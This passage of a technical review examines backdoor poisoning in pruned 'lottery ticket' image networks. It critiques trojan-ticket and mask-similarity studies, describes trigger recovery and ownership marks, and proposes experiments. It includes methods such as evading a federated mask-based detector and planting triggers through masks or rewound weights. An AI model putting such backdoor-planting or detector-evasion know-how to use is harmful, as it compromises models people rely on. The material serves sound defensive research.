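At pruning rates of 30%, 50% and 70%, two random masks would be expected to agree on 58%, 50% and 58% of positions, respectively. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 at the 70% rate, the benign and poisoned masks agreed on 58.25% of positions, almost exactly the level expected by chance.

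We can also calculate how many channels the two tickets share. Each keeps 30% of all channels, and their masks disagree on 41.75%. Only the benign ticket keeps half of those, or 20.9% of all channels. The two tickets therefore share 9.1% of all channels, which is 30.4% of each ticket. Random masks would share 30%, so in this case, at least, there is no sign of shared key neurons.

In other cases the agreement was well above chance, but the masks could still have no special channels in common. The method ranks channels across the whole network, so some layers may lose far more than others. For example, if half the channels are in layers that lose 90% of their channels and the other half are in layers that lose 10%, the overall pruning rate is 50%. Two masks that follow these layer rates but are otherwise random agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of positions. Ruling this out would require computing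 the chance level separately for each layer.

The 100% agreement between benign masks doesn't show how much masks vary without poisoning. Both benign runs used the same seed, data and starting weights, so the second repeated the first. The right control would draw several benign tickets with different seeds, measure how much their masks agree with each other, and check whether the poisoned masks' agreement with them falls outside that range.

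Part of this control already existed for tickets made by removing individual weights. Grosse and Backes (2020), in *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?*, trained a small image network on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, always with clean data. They drew five tickets from each of five sets of starting weights, letting the order of the training images and other randomness vary. Within each layer, tickets from the same starting weights overlapped barely more than chance would predict. In three of the deeper ResNet18 layers, for example, the overlap was between 0% and 5%, compared with an expected overlap of about 2.5%.

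When Grosse and Backes fixed part of the randomness, tickets overlapped more than chance would predict, even when they were trained on different datasets, such as clothing and handwritten digits. This suggests another explanation for the agreement of up to 80%. The benign and poisoned runs shared a seed and 95% of their images, so their masks could be similar whether or not the backdoor used the same neurons as the real task. This explanation is tentative because Grosse and Backes trained their networks for only 15 epochs, and channel masks may be more repeatable than weight masks. Haoran You and colleagues showed that channel masks settle early in training, but they compared epochs within the same run, not separate runs.

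Backdoors may well share neurons with the ordinary task, as *Temporal Poisoning* suggests for spiking networks. But a mask lists only which channels remain. To find out what a shared channel does, researchers would have to switch it off and measure the effect on clean and triggered images, as Li, Jiang and Yi did with single filters.

### Detecting attackers by their masks

Yin and colleagues' proposed detector uses the same comparison. The server measures how similar the clients' tickets are and treats a ticket that differs too much from the rest as a sign of an attack. The server doesn't need to see any client's data, which is an advantage in federated learning.

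The detector works only if honest clients have similar masks, which the fixed seed guaranteed in the experiment. In LotteryFL's CIFAR-10 experiments, however, 400 clients each had images from only two classes, with 5, 10 or 20 images per class. Li, Sun and colleagues expected that the clients' tickets might not overlap much, and relied on this to give each client a personalised model. An honest client with only images of cats and trucks could therefore look as unusual as an attacker. Grosse and Backes's results suggest that even clients with identical data could have very different masks if they train on it in different orders.

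An attacker could try to evade the detector by finding the mask on clean data and then training the weights on poisoned data. The server would receive an ordinary mask. Tests of the detector should include this attack, which would succeed only if a ticket with a clean mask can learn the trigger. Lockdown, a later federated defence that trains sparse networks from scratch, also compares clients' masks, but uses them to remove individual weights rather than to reject clients.

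### Later tests

No one seems to have published a replication of this experiment. Early-bird tickets are still used, but for other purposes. *Early-Bird Diffusion* (2025) uses them to train image generators with less computation. *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (2026) uses a small warm-up dataset to choose a mask early in pretraining, then keeps the mask fixed for the rest of pretraining. The mask is kept secret so that people without it can't easily fine-tune the released model. An attacker might be able to poison the large pretraining dataset but not the small warm-up one, so it is realistic to test a mask that was chosen on clean data and then trained on poisoned data.

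Chen and colleagues ran the closest later experiment, removing individual weights and rewinding the rest before each round of retraining on poisoned data. Below 90% sparsity, their tickets kept the dense network's clean accuracy and attack success. Chen and colleagues measured both on the same network, which avoids the main problem with the study by Yin and colleagues. But they rewound to epoch 3 rather than step 0, so even these tickets didn't learn the backdoor entirely from scratch. Nobody seems to have published a test of a backdoor in a ticket rewound to step 0.

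## What happens to the backdoor when nearly all weights are removed?

Chen and colleagues kept pruning far beyond 90% sparsity, until the network could barely classify ordinary images. One resulting network, with about 0.05% of its weights left, assigned 94.49% of triggered images to the attacker's target class and had a clean accuracy of only 11.38%. They concluded that pruning had removed the real task and kept the backdoor. But a network that assigns nearly every image to the target class, with or without the trigger, would produce similar figures. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the network assigned images without the trigger to the target class, which would distinguish the two cases.

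### How the experiment worked

The main experiments used ResNet-20s, a version of ResNet-20 for small images, and the CIFAR-10 attack with 500 stamped images. The stamp was either a grey square or a coloured patch. Other runs used the networks VGG-16, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-100, and the datasets CIFAR-100 and Restricted ImageNet, which has larger photographs in nine classes.

Chen and colleagues also tried a clean-label attack with perturbed images. They give the poisoning rate as 1% for both attacks, but according to their appendix, the clean-label attack perturbed every image in the target class. On CIFAR-10, that would be 5,000 images, or 10% of the training set.

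Chen and colleagues used iterative magnitude pruning, with 20% pruned per round and the weights rewound to epoch 3 of a 200-epoch training run on CIFAR-10. Once the network reached the target sparsity, they tested it without rewinding. They call this network a trojan ticket.

The network Chen and colleagues tested had therefore just lost a fifth of its weights and had no further training to adjust. A lottery ticket in the usual sense would be rewound and trained to the end with the same mask, but they don't report results for that network. They compare the trojan ticket with a copy fine-tuned for ten steps on the same poisoned data. At 128 images per step, the copy is trained on 1,280 images, about 13 of them poisoned.

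### Attack success at different sparsities

Below 90% sparsity, the trojan ticket kept both the clean accuracy and the attack success of the dense network. This is strong evidence of a backdoor, because a network with 90% clean accuracy can assign at most 20% of the untriggered test images to the target class: the 10% that belong there and the 10% it gets wrong. If attack success is close to 100%, the trigger must account for at least about 80 points of it. The result is not very surprising, since ResNet-20 still has about 27,000 weights at 90% sparsity, and each round had trained them on the poisoned images again.

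At higher sparsities, clean accuracy fell faster than attack success. Chen and colleagues report on their project page that both eventually dropped to a low level, and that attack success then rose sharply at one sparsity while clean accuracy stayed low. They call the network at this peak the winning trojan ticket. With the coloured patch, it had the 94.49% attack success and 11.38% clean accuracy given above.

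When each round prunes 20% of the remaining weights, only round 34 leaves a share that rounds to 0.05%, so this ticket had about 139 weights. That is roughly seven for each of the network's 20 or so layers. The final pruning step removed about 35 of the 174 or so weights left by the previous round. With the grey square, the peak came above 99.97% sparsity, when at most about 82 weights remained.

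A backdoor could exist in such a small network. Skip connections in ResNets carry a signal past a layer even if that layer has no weights left. A few weights that respond to a coloured patch and a few that connect this response to the target class might be enough. In the two-weight example, pruning also removed the task and kept the backdoor when the trigger was faint.

### A network that always gives the same answer

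The winning trojan ticket's figures are close to those of a broken network that assigns every CIFAR-10 image to the target class, which has 10% clean accuracy and 100% attack success. At 11.38% clean accuracy, it classifies 1,138 of the 10,000 test images correctly. Suppose these include all 1,000 images of the target class. Then only 138 of the other 9,000 are correct, and the remaining 8,862 could all be going to the target class. This gives two upper limits:

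- **Untriggered target rate:** 8,862 / 9,000 = 98.5%.
- **Share of all test images assigned to the target class without the trigger:** (8,862 + 1,000) / 10,000 = 98.6%.

Chen and colleagues calculate attack success over all test images, so the 98.6% limit is the one that applies to their 94.49%. Because the limit is higher, the trigger may have had no effect. Suppose the network assigned the same 9,449 images to the target class with and without the patch. If 980 of those images belonged there, the network would need to get only 158 of the other 551 images right to reach 1,138 correct answers in total. But the untriggered target rate could also be close to zero, in which case the backdoor would be real.

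Pruning can produce networks that give nearly constant answers. Saikumar and Varghese (2025), in *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning*, removed the smallest 90% of the weights of a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested it without retraining. Accuracy fell from 91.57% to 11.79%, and the network put over 99.4% of the test images in a single class. This network had no backdoor, but if an attacker had happened to choose that class as the target, a patch that did nothing would have had an attack success rate of about 99%.

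Saikumar and Varghese trace the collapse to batch normalization, a step that rescales each layer's output using an average and a spread stored during training. With fewer weights, a layer's output varies less from image to image, but the network still divides it by the old, larger spread. The differences between images therefore shrink at each layer, until all images look nearly the same by the end of the network. For example, if each layer keeps 90% of the variance, only about 7% is left after 25 layers.

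When Saikumar and Varghese recalculated the stored averages and spreads from 50 batches of training images, without changing any trained weights, accuracy rose from 11.79% to 49.16%.

Chen and colleagues pruned more gradually, with a full training run between pruning steps, so their networks may not have collapsed in the same way. Losing 20% of its weights at once needn't harm a network that has many to spare. Saikumar and Varghese's dense network still had 89.98% accuracy after losing 40% at once. But a network with 174 weights probably has few that it can lose without damage.

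### Why the constant answer might be the target class

The patch attack can make a collapsed network pick the target class for every image, rather than the tenth of the time expected if it picked among ten classes at random. A network that can't tell images apart does best in training by matching the overall frequency of each label, so its top answer is the most common label. If the attacker takes the 500 poisoned images evenly from all ten classes, the target class becomes the most common, with 5,450 training images compared with 4,950 for every other class. On CIFAR-100 the imbalance would be much larger, because about 500 extra images roughly double the size of the target class.

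This argument doesn't apply to the clean-label attack, because that attack doesn't change the number of images per class. If a network trained on its data put every image in the target class, there would have to be another reason.

The sudden rise in attack success also fits a collapsed network that assigns every input to the same class, if that class changes from round to round. Attack success would be near 100% in rounds where it was the target class and near 0% in the others. Even if the class were random in each round, with ten classes the chance of it being the target in at least one of eight collapsed rounds is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. A search for peak attack success would then find that round. A real backdoor could also produce a sudden rise, for instance if pruning removes the last weights that oppose the trigger, as in the two-weight example.

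### The trojan score

A defender doesn't know the trigger, so they can't measure attack success directly. Chen and colleagues therefore look for the winning trojan ticket with the stability test that Frankle and colleagues used on lottery tickets. Two networks pass if the error stays about the same along the straight line between their weights, and they are then called linearly mode connected. Frankle and colleagues checked 30 points along the line and required the highest error to be less than 2 percentage points above the average error of the two networks.

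Chen and colleagues apply the same measure to the trojan ticket and its fine-tuned copy. Write φ₁ for the ticket, φ₂ for the copy, and E for the error on the training data. The trojan score is

S = max E(αφ₁ + (1 − α)φ₂) − (E(φ₁) + E(φ₂)) / 2,

where the maximum is over all α from 0 to 1. Setting α = 1 gives the ticket, α = 0 gives the copy, and α = 0.5 gives a network whose weights are halfway between them. Chen and colleagues expect a score near zero if there is no backdoor, because ten steps of fine-tuning should then make little difference. In their poisoned networks, the score peaked at the same sparsity as attack success.

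But the score can be high even when there is no barrier between the two networks. Suppose the ticket has an error of 89%, the copy has 69%, and the error falls steadily along the line between them. The highest error on the line is then the ticket's 89%, and the average of the two ends is 79%, so the score is 10 points. In general, the score is at least half the difference between the two errors. *Model Merging* (2026) explains that a barrier of zero means the loss on the line never rises above the average of its ends, which is impossible if one end is worse than the other.

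This wasn't a serious problem for Frankle and colleagues, because they trained both copies to the end under the same conditions, so the errors should have been similar. But Chen and colleagues compare a network that has just been damaged with one that has started to recover. A high score could therefore just mean that ten steps of training repaired a lot of damage, whether or not the data were poisoned.

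Much of that repair could come from batch normalization, because training normally updates the stored averages and spreads as well as the weights. Chen and colleagues' code uses PyTorch, which by default moves each stored value 10% of the way towards the value for the current batch at every step. That closes 52% of the gap after seven steps and 65% after ten. They found that about seven steps were enough to identify the winning trojan ticket reliably. This timing is consistent with the explanation, but testing it would require updating the stored values without changing the weights.

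Chen and colleagues' tests on clean data give some support to the score. If it measured only repair, it should peak about as often without poisoning as with it. It showed a false peak in two of ten runs on clean data, and it failed to locate the winning trojan ticket in three of ten runs with the clean-label attack. The samples are small, so two false peaks in ten runs is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Chen and colleagues also don't say how high a peak must be to count as a sign of poisoning.

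Fine-tuning also lowered attack success. This suggests that the backdoor does not lie mostly in the mask, although Chen and colleagues took it as a sign that it does. The ticket and its fine-tuned copy have the same mask, so a difference in attack success must come from the weights or the stored batch-normalization values. The fine-tuning data still contained patched images with the target label, which should have helped to preserve a real backdoor. But if the network was predicting the same class for every image, a little training could easily have changed that.

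The method needs no clean data, but it needs the poisoned training set, which someone who downloads a finished model usually doesn't have. Chen and colleagues suggest that organizations that distribute models could use the method before release, but acknowledge that pruning makes it slow.

### Recovering the trigger from the ticket

Chen and colleagues' main evidence that the ticket contains a backdoor is that they could use it to reconstruct a working trigger. They followed an earlier defence called Neural Cleanse, which searches for the smallest patch that makes a network give a particular answer. If z marks which pixels to replace and δ gives their new values, the patched version of an image x is

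x′ = (1 − z) ⊙ x + z ⊙ δ.

For each class t, the search adjusts z and δ to make the network predict t while keeping the patch small and smooth. A backdoor acts as a shortcut to the target class, so the class that needs the smallest patch is the likely target. Most defences of this kind need some clean images for x, but Chen and colleagues used 100 images of random noise instead.

They then trimmed the recovered patch to the size of the real one, which is 25 pixels for CIFAR-10, stamped it on test images, and measured how often it worked. Patches recovered from the winning trojan ticket did better than those from the dense poisoned network in every setting below:

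| Network, data and attack | Dense network: target class identified? | Dense network: patch success | Trojan ticket: target class identified? | Trojan ticket: patch success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20s, CIFAR-10, coloured patch | Yes | 48.0% | Yes | 99.6% |
| ResNet-20s, CIFAR-10, grey square | Yes | 71.4% | Yes | 91.2% |
| ResNet-20s, CIFAR-10, clean-label | Yes | 9.6% | Yes | 99.8% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10, coloured patch | Yes | 33.6% | Yes | 100.0% |
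| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, coloured patch | No | 13.0% | Yes | 81.8% |
| ResNet-20s, CIFAR-100, coloured patch | Yes | 13.8% | Yes | 98.7% |
| ResNet-18, Restricted ImageNet, coloured patch | No | 9.8% | Yes | 98.7% |

How much this proves depends on which network classified the patched images. If the dense network classified images stamped with the ticket's patch, a success rate of 99.6% would be excellent evidence that the ticket contains real information about the trigger. A patch found in a network that always gives the same answer would have no reason to work on another network.

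If the search and the test used the ticket itself, the same results could occur because the ticket assigns nearly every image to the target class even without a patch. The search would then find that this class needs the smallest patch, and the patch would appear to succeed on nearly every test image.

Chen and colleagues don't specify which network they used to measure the recovered patch's success. Their instructions for the recovery program list only one model file as input, which suggests that the program tests the patch on the network it came from. A result in their appendix also suggests this. On one sparse network trained on Restricted ImageNet, the real trigger rarely worked, and the search chose class 5, which had no planted backdoor, but the recovered patch succeeded 99.6% of the time. On the dense network, the search also chose a wrong class, and that patch succeeded only 9.8%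 of the time. The simplest explanation for the 99.6% is that they measured it on the sparse network, which already assigned nearly everything to class 5. This isn't certain, because a patch can sometimes mislead a network that has no backdoor.

The same problem appears on CIFAR-10. In a sparse network where the real coloured-patch trigger rarely worked, the search picked the wrong class and recovered a patch with a success rate of 58.5%. For the clean-label attack, the figure was 64.3%. A high success rate for a recovered patch is therefore not enough to show that the network has a backdoor.

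Other results are harder to explain by a network that always answers with the target class, since such a network would need no patch. With the coloured patch on CIFAR-10, the recovered patch had a size of 29.8 before trimming, close to the 25 pixels of the real one. But the search doesn't always find the smallest possible patch, especially since Chen and colleagues stopped it early to save time. The recovered sizes also varied a lot, with 14.0 for the clean-label attack and 193.1 for Restricted ImageNet, where the real patch covered 4,096 pixels (64 by 64).

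Chen and colleagues also ran the search on a ticket from clean CIFAR-10 data. The patch sizes for the ten classes ranged from 240 to 476, so no class stood out. If pruning had made this ticket always predict the same class, that class should have needed a much smaller patch. Poisoning therefore seems to change what the search finds, at least in this comparison. The change in label frequencies could explain this for the stamped-image attacks but not for the clean-label attack, so the clean-label result, 99.8% against 9.6%, is the best support for a real backdoor.

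The ticket's advantage over the dense network also depends on how well the search worked on the dense network. For Restricted ImageNet, that search picked the wrong class. But when Chen and colleagues looked at the patch for the true target class, it succeeded 97.7% of the time, compared with 98.7% for the ticket's patch. The dense network also contained the trigger, and the search had failed only to pick the right class.

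### Do other pruning methods give the same result?

Chen and colleagues compared iterative magnitude pruning with three other methods on ResNet-20s with the coloured patch. One-shot magnitude pruning, which removes weights in a single step, and SNIP, which chooses weights using a gradient-based score, also produced a winning trojan ticket, but random pruning didn't. They concluded that choosing suitable weights is important for keeping the backdoor.

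The success of one-shot pruning is weak evidence for this, because Saikumar and Varghese's network collapsed after the same kind of pruning, at only 90% sparsity. Chen and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the network after one-shot pruning. If they didn't, we would expect a network above 99% sparsity to give nearly the same answer for every input.

SNIP has a related weakness. *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (2020) proves that, in a simple fully connected network, the total gradient-based score is the same for every layer. The weights in the largest layer therefore have the lowest average score, and a method that scores the weights only once will remove that whole layer if it prunes heavily enough. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) notes that magnitude pruning can also remove whole layers at very high sparsity. In a network without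 skip connections, an empty layer cuts the output off from the image, so the output can't depend on the trigger. ResNet-20 has skip connections around most of its layers, so the SNIP ticket might still respond to the patch.

Random pruning is more informative, because it probably does disconnect the output from the image. ResNet-20's first layer has only 432 weights (16 filters, each covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours). If random pruning keeps 139 of the network's 274,000 weights, there is about an 80% chance that none of them is in the first layer. The network then assigns every image to the same class. Since Chen and colleagues found no winning trojan ticket, that class apparently wasn't the target. Label frequencies therefore don't always pull a collapsed network towards the target class, which weakens that part of the objection. But a class chosen at random would also differ from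 the target nine times out of ten.

Removing 10% or 20% of the remaining weights per round produced a winning trojan ticket, but removing 40% didn't. Chen and colleagues suggest that 40% is too aggressive to preserve the backdoor. The result would also fit the constant-answer explanation, because larger steps give the answer fewer chances to land on the target class. Going from 99% to 99.97% sparsity takes about 16 rounds at 20% per round, but only about seven at 40%.

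### A test of the constant-answer explanation

No one seems to have published a replication or detailed criticism of the winning trojan ticket. The most useful test would be to run the ticket on ordinary test images and count how many it assigns to the target class. A share near 10% would mean that the 94.49% attack success comes from a backdoor, while a share near 94% would mean that the trigger does nothing. Chen and colleagues published their code and a pretrained ResNet-20 for the coloured patch, which someone could use as a starting point.

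The same person could recalculate the stored batch-normalization values without changing the weights, then again measure attack success with and without the trigger. They could also stamp the patch recovered from the ticket onto images and test these on the dense network. Rewinding the ticket and training it fully on the poisoned data would show whether a network with 139 weights can learn the backdoor or only appears to have one just after pruning.

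## Can a ticket carry the backdoor into clean retraining?

Finding a winning ticket takes many training runs, so engineers have good reason to download a published one and train it on their own clean data. If the publisher's data were poisoned, the ticket could carry the backdoor in its mask, its rewound weights, or both. Nobody seems to have published the attack success rate of such a ticket after clean retraining. Indirect evidence suggests the rewound weights are the greater risk, because a network can learn a trigger within a few epochs. A mask could also carry some response to the trigger, but there is less reason to expect that response to survive.

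### What a mask can store

At 90% sparsity, a mask for ResNet-20's 274,000 weights can hold about 128,000 bits. A trigger such as a coloured patch of 5 by 5 pixels takes only 600 bits, so the mask has plenty of room for one. It is harder to tell whether a mask can make a network respond to a trigger that its weights never learned.

*Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou, Lan and colleagues, 2019) showed that a mask alone can make an untrained network perform an ordinary task better than chance. Zhou and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, found a mask by magnitude pruning, and applied it to the network's original random weights. Without further training, the network classified nearly 40% of the digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. Another mask, which kept weights that were large after training and still had their original sign, reached about 80% on MNIST and 24%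 on CIFAR-10. Zhou and colleagues called such masks supermasks.

They explain this by saying that masking is itself a kind of training. Magnitude pruning removes weights that end up near zero. Many of these moved towards zero during training, so setting them to zero in the untrained network moves them in the same direction as training would.

Masks work much better when they are optimised for the task, even though the weights stay untrained. Zhou and colleagues reached 95.3% accuracy on MNIST and 65.4% on CIFAR-10 this way. With two further changes to the size of the weights, they reached 98.0% and 76.5%, compared with 97.7% and 78.3% for ordinary trained networks. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues, 2019) reports that untrained subnetworks approach the accuracy of trained networks as the random network gets wider and deeper. *What's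 Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2021) applies a similar method to translation. Using word representations from earlier training, its masks reached 98% and 92% of the translation scores of two trained models.

A malicious publisher could presumably optimise a mask to respond to a trigger. An attacker who only poisons the data can't, because iterative magnitude pruning chooses the mask by the size of the trained weights. The nearly 40% result is therefore more relevant here. It shows that a magnitude mask can store part of a function, but since it involved no trigger, it doesn't show that poisoning stores a backdoor in the mask.

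### How poisoning could put a trigger in the mask

A small example shows how this might happen. Suppose four weights connect four corner pixels to the score of the target class. The pixels are 0 in clean images and 1 in triggered ones, so the trigger raises the score by the sum of the four weights. They start at 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3, which sum to 0. Training on poisoned data adds 0.2 to each, while training on clean data leaves them alone. We then remove the two smallest weights and rewind the others to step 0:

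| Data used to find the mask | Weights after training | Weights kept, after rewinding | Effect of the trigger on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Clean | 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 | 0.3, −0.3 | 0 |

The trained network's response to the trigger was 0.8, and the poisoned mask preserves half of it without keeping any trained values, by selecting starting weights that already happened to point the right way. This works only with the original starting weights, because fresh random weights in the same two positions would sum to zero on average. Someone who downloads a mask and draws new starting weights should therefore face less risk. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) similarly concludes, from small models, that a ticket consists of a mask and its initial values.

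Clean retraining might still remove the response. The clean images in the example never use the corner pixels, so nothing in retraining maintains those weights, and weight decay steadily shrinks them. With the training settings that Chen and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, a weight that no image used would shrink by about 18% per epoch, leaving less than a millionth of it after 100 epochs. In a real network, however, clean images probably use many of the same weights. Retraining would then keep some of them and change others, with effects on the backdoor that are hard to predict.

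Tickets also tend to return to the solution they came from. In *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020) rewound pruned networks, retrained them, and compared their predictions with those of the original pruned networks. For an MNIST network at 95% sparsity, rewound to step 0, the predictions differed on 0.9% of test images, compared with 2.8% when the same mask was used with random starting weights. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet at 80% sparsity and rewound to a point early in training, the figures were 9.4% and 20.3%.

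If the original pruned network had a backdoor, a ticket that returns to nearly the same solution might recover it. But Evci and colleagues retrained on the same data they used to find the mask. Clean retraining removes the images from which the network learned the trigger. Two networks can make the same predictions on every clean image and still respond differently to triggered ones.

For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, tickets seem to return to the previous pruning round's solution only when rewound to a later training step. *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Paul, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared rewinding to steps 0, 250 and 2,000. Only tickets rewound to step 2,000 matched the dense network's accuracy, and only they could be joined to the previous round's solution by a straight line along which error did not rise. At 128 images per step, 2,000 steps are about five epochs, so an engineer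 who wants an accurate ticket may have to rewind to weights that have already been trained on the poisoned images for that long.

### Ownership marks in lottery tickets

In *You are caught stealing my winning lottery ticket!*, Xuxi Chen, Tianlong Chen and colleagues (2021) deliberately put two kinds of mark into winning tickets and tested whether the marks survive. Winning tickets take a lot of computation to find, so they wanted owners to be able to prove that a ticket was theirs.

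The first is a QR code in the mask. They recorded which pairs of channels in an early layer still had a connection, which gives a grid of zeros and ones. They then found the part of the grid that already looked most like the code and changed the mask there to match it. This lowered a ResNet-20's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.66% to 91.37%.

Fine-tuning can't damage the code, because it changes the remaining weights but not which ones are missing. Further pruning can damage it, though how soon differed between the two networks. In ResNet-20, the code spelled "signature" and was still readable after magnitude pruning removed another 10% of the weights, but at 20% it read "sigiature". In ResNet-18, the code was already garbled at 10%.

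The second mark is a set of abstract images, each with a label that the owner has chosen. Xuxi Chen and colleagues added them to the training data when they retrained the ticket. An owner can then test a suspected copy by sending it these images, without access to its weights. The marked ResNet-20 tickets gave the chosen label for about 90% of the images, while unmarked tickets did so for 16% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on CIFAR-100. Further pruning had the following effect:

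| Further pruning | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Owner's images, CIFAR-10 ticket | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Owner's images, CIFAR-100 ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.46% | 91% | 65.39% | 90% |
| 5% | 91.33% | 89% | 64.78% | 91% |
| 10% | 90.66% | 90% | 62.96% | 73% |
| 20% | 87.86% | 81% | 50.14% | 16% |
| 50% | 33.04% | 18% | 8.56% | 0% |

Xuxi Chen and colleagues conclude that a thief can't prune this mark away without ruining the network. The CIFAR-10 results support this conclusion better than the CIFAR-100 results, where removing 10% of the weights lowered accuracy by 2.4 points overall but by 17 points on the owner's images. The network probably has to memorise these images individually, and pruning tends to erase such memorised exceptions.

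Neither mark shows that a ticket can carry a backdoor into clean retraining. The QR code survives any retraining that doesn't change the mask, but it doesn't make the network do anything, and someone has to extract and decode it. A backdoor, by contrast, has to change the network's answers, and the attacker who poisons the data can't choose which weights remain.

The owner's images do change the network's answers, so they are closer to a backdoor. But Xuxi Chen and colleagues added them to the training data only when they retrained the ticket, after pruning had chosen the mask. They also fine-tuned the marked CIFAR-10 ticket on CIFAR-100 and the marked CIFAR-100 ticket on CIFAR-10, which could have tested whether learned responses survive training on new data. They report the accuracy on the new task, but not how often the fine-tuned networks still gave the owner's labels.

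### Do the rewound weights already contain the backdoor?

*Quarantine* rewinds weights to epoch 3. Unlike weights rewound to step 0, these have already been trained on the poisoned images. Whether they contain the backdoor depends on how quickly the network learns the trigger.

A network can learn a backdoor very quickly. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, the average loss on poisoned CIFAR-10 images was almost zero after two epochs for six of the nine attacks, and fell more slowly for the other three. With any of the six fast attacks, weights saved at epoch 3 would probably contain a working backdoor.

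But those experiments used a poisoning rate of 10% and no random shifts or crops of the training images. Two epochs at that rate give the network 10,000 poisoned examples, counting repeats. Three epochs at the 1% rate in *Quarantine* give it 1,500, and it would take 20 epochs to reach 10,000. The number of examples isn't the only thing that matters, but we can't assume the result at 10% holds at 1%.

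*BackdoorBench* confirms that networks learn the trigger more slowly at lower poisoning rates and with fainter triggers. All the poisoned images have the same target label, so they push the weights in similar directions, especially early in training, which helps the network learn the trigger quickly. At a rate of 0.1%, however, there are too few poisoned images to dominate the updates. The patch in *Quarantine* was also small, which can slow learning.

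Attackers can slow the learning further. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Guo, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) studied attacks that also add cover samples, which are triggered images with their correct labels. These make the trigger a less reliable clue to the target class, so the network fits the clean images first. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), an attack designed to make the network learn poisoned images slowly still reached 99.99% attack success on CIFAR-10, with 88.23% clean accuracy.

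Attackers use slow triggers, which the network learns late, to get past defences that look for suspiciously easy training images. But a slow trigger is less likely to be in the weights at epoch 3. An attacker who wants the backdoor to spread through published tickets would therefore prefer a fast trigger, which is easier for the publisher to detect.

Even if the backdoor is present at epoch 3, it must survive pruning and almost a full course of clean training. The clean data contain no triggered images with correct labels, so training on them doesn't directly teach the network to ignore the trigger. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* cites earlier work in which fine-tuning failed to remove newer backdoors. But retraining a ticket from epoch 3 is a harsher test, because it usually lasts much longer than fine-tuning and starts at a high learning rate. A backdoor trained for only three epochs may also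 be easier to remove.

### An experiment that would settle the question

Yin and colleagues came closest to running the experiment, but they did not report the attack success of the tickets they retrained on clean data. They drew these tickets at several poisoning rates, and the tickets' clean accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary tickets. Their code is public, so someone could repeat the runs and test the retrained networks on triggered images.

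A full experiment would cover all four combinations of clean and poisoned data, with tickets rewound to step 0 and to epoch 3. The epoch 3 tickets need extra controls, because a poisoned run supplies both the mask and the weights. One way to separate them is to start a clean run and a poisoned run from the same random weights and then swap their masks. A random mask with the same sparsity in each layer would show whether the early weights can carry the backdoor without a mask chosen by training. After clean retraining, the comparisons would be:

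| Mask | Starting weights | If the backdoor is present after clean retraining |
|---|---|---|
| From the clean run | Step 0 | Something is wrong with the test, since the network has had no contact with poisoned data |
| From the poisoned run | Step 0 | The mask carried it |
| From the poisoned run | Epoch 3 of the clean run | The mask carried it |
| From the clean run | Epoch 3 of the poisoned run | The weights carried it |
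| Random | Epoch 3 of the poisoned run | The weights carried it, even without a trained mask |
| From the poisoned run | Epoch 3 of the poisoned run | The mask, the weights or both carried it |

Retraining the same six networks on poisoned data would complete the four combinations, including a clean mask with poisoned retraining, which nobody seems to have tested with lottery tickets. For each network, the researchers should report clean accuracy, attack success and the untriggered target rate, both before and after retraining. The earlier measurements would show whether the backdoor was missing from the start or disappeared later.

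The experiment would be practical because ResNet-20 is small. Each random seed would need four series of pruning, one for each combination of data and rewinding point. Ten rounds in each series would bring the network to about 89% sparsity. With five seeds, that makes 200 training runs, plus 60 to retrain the six networks on clean and on poisoned data.

The same tickets could also show whether a mask makes a backdoor easier to relearn. A ticket might not respond to the trigger after clean retraining, but might learn the backdoor from fewer poisoned images than usual if its next owner's data are also poisoned. To test this, researchers could retrain tickets with clean and poisoned masks from step 0 on data with 10, 50 or 100 poisoned images, and compare their attack success rates.

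## Does training a sparse network from scratch keep the backdoor out?

The little evidence available suggests that a network trained sparse from the start can still learn a backdoor, even though it has fewer weights to learn it with than a dense network. In the closest test, *Lockdown* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) trained networks with a fixed 75% of the weights missing, and the trigger still worked on 49% to 85% of test images. *Lockdown* brought this below 10% in most settings by letting which weights were missing change during training, then deleting weights that few participants had kept. The deletion step requires many participants training the network together, so someone training a sparse network alone can't use it.

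### Masks chosen before training

The simplest method leaves out a random set of weights and keeps that set fixed throughout training. It still needs a rule for how much to remove from each layer, because a small layer can safely lose fewer weights than a large one. A common rule, the Erdős–Rényi kernel (ERK), removes a smaller share from small layers. In one comparison by Huang and colleagues, networks using ERK reached 90.1% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, while networks with the same sparsity in every layer reached 81.7%.

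*SNIP* uses training data to choose the mask, but does so before training begins. The idea, as *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) explains it, is to attach a switch to every weight and ask how sensitive the loss is to turning that switch down slightly. For a weight θ and loss L, this gives the score

|θ · ∂L/∂θ|.

SNIP keeps the weights with the highest scores, then trains them normally. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 scores 0.01, and a weight of 0.1 with a gradient of 0.3 scores 0.03. SNIP would keep the second weight, while magnitude pruning would keep the first.

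GraSP (gradient signal preservation) also chooses a fixed mask before training. The size of the whole network's gradient indicates how quickly training can lower the loss, and GraSP estimates how removing each weight would change that size. It then removes the weights whose absence would shrink the gradient least or enlarge it.

### Masks that change during training

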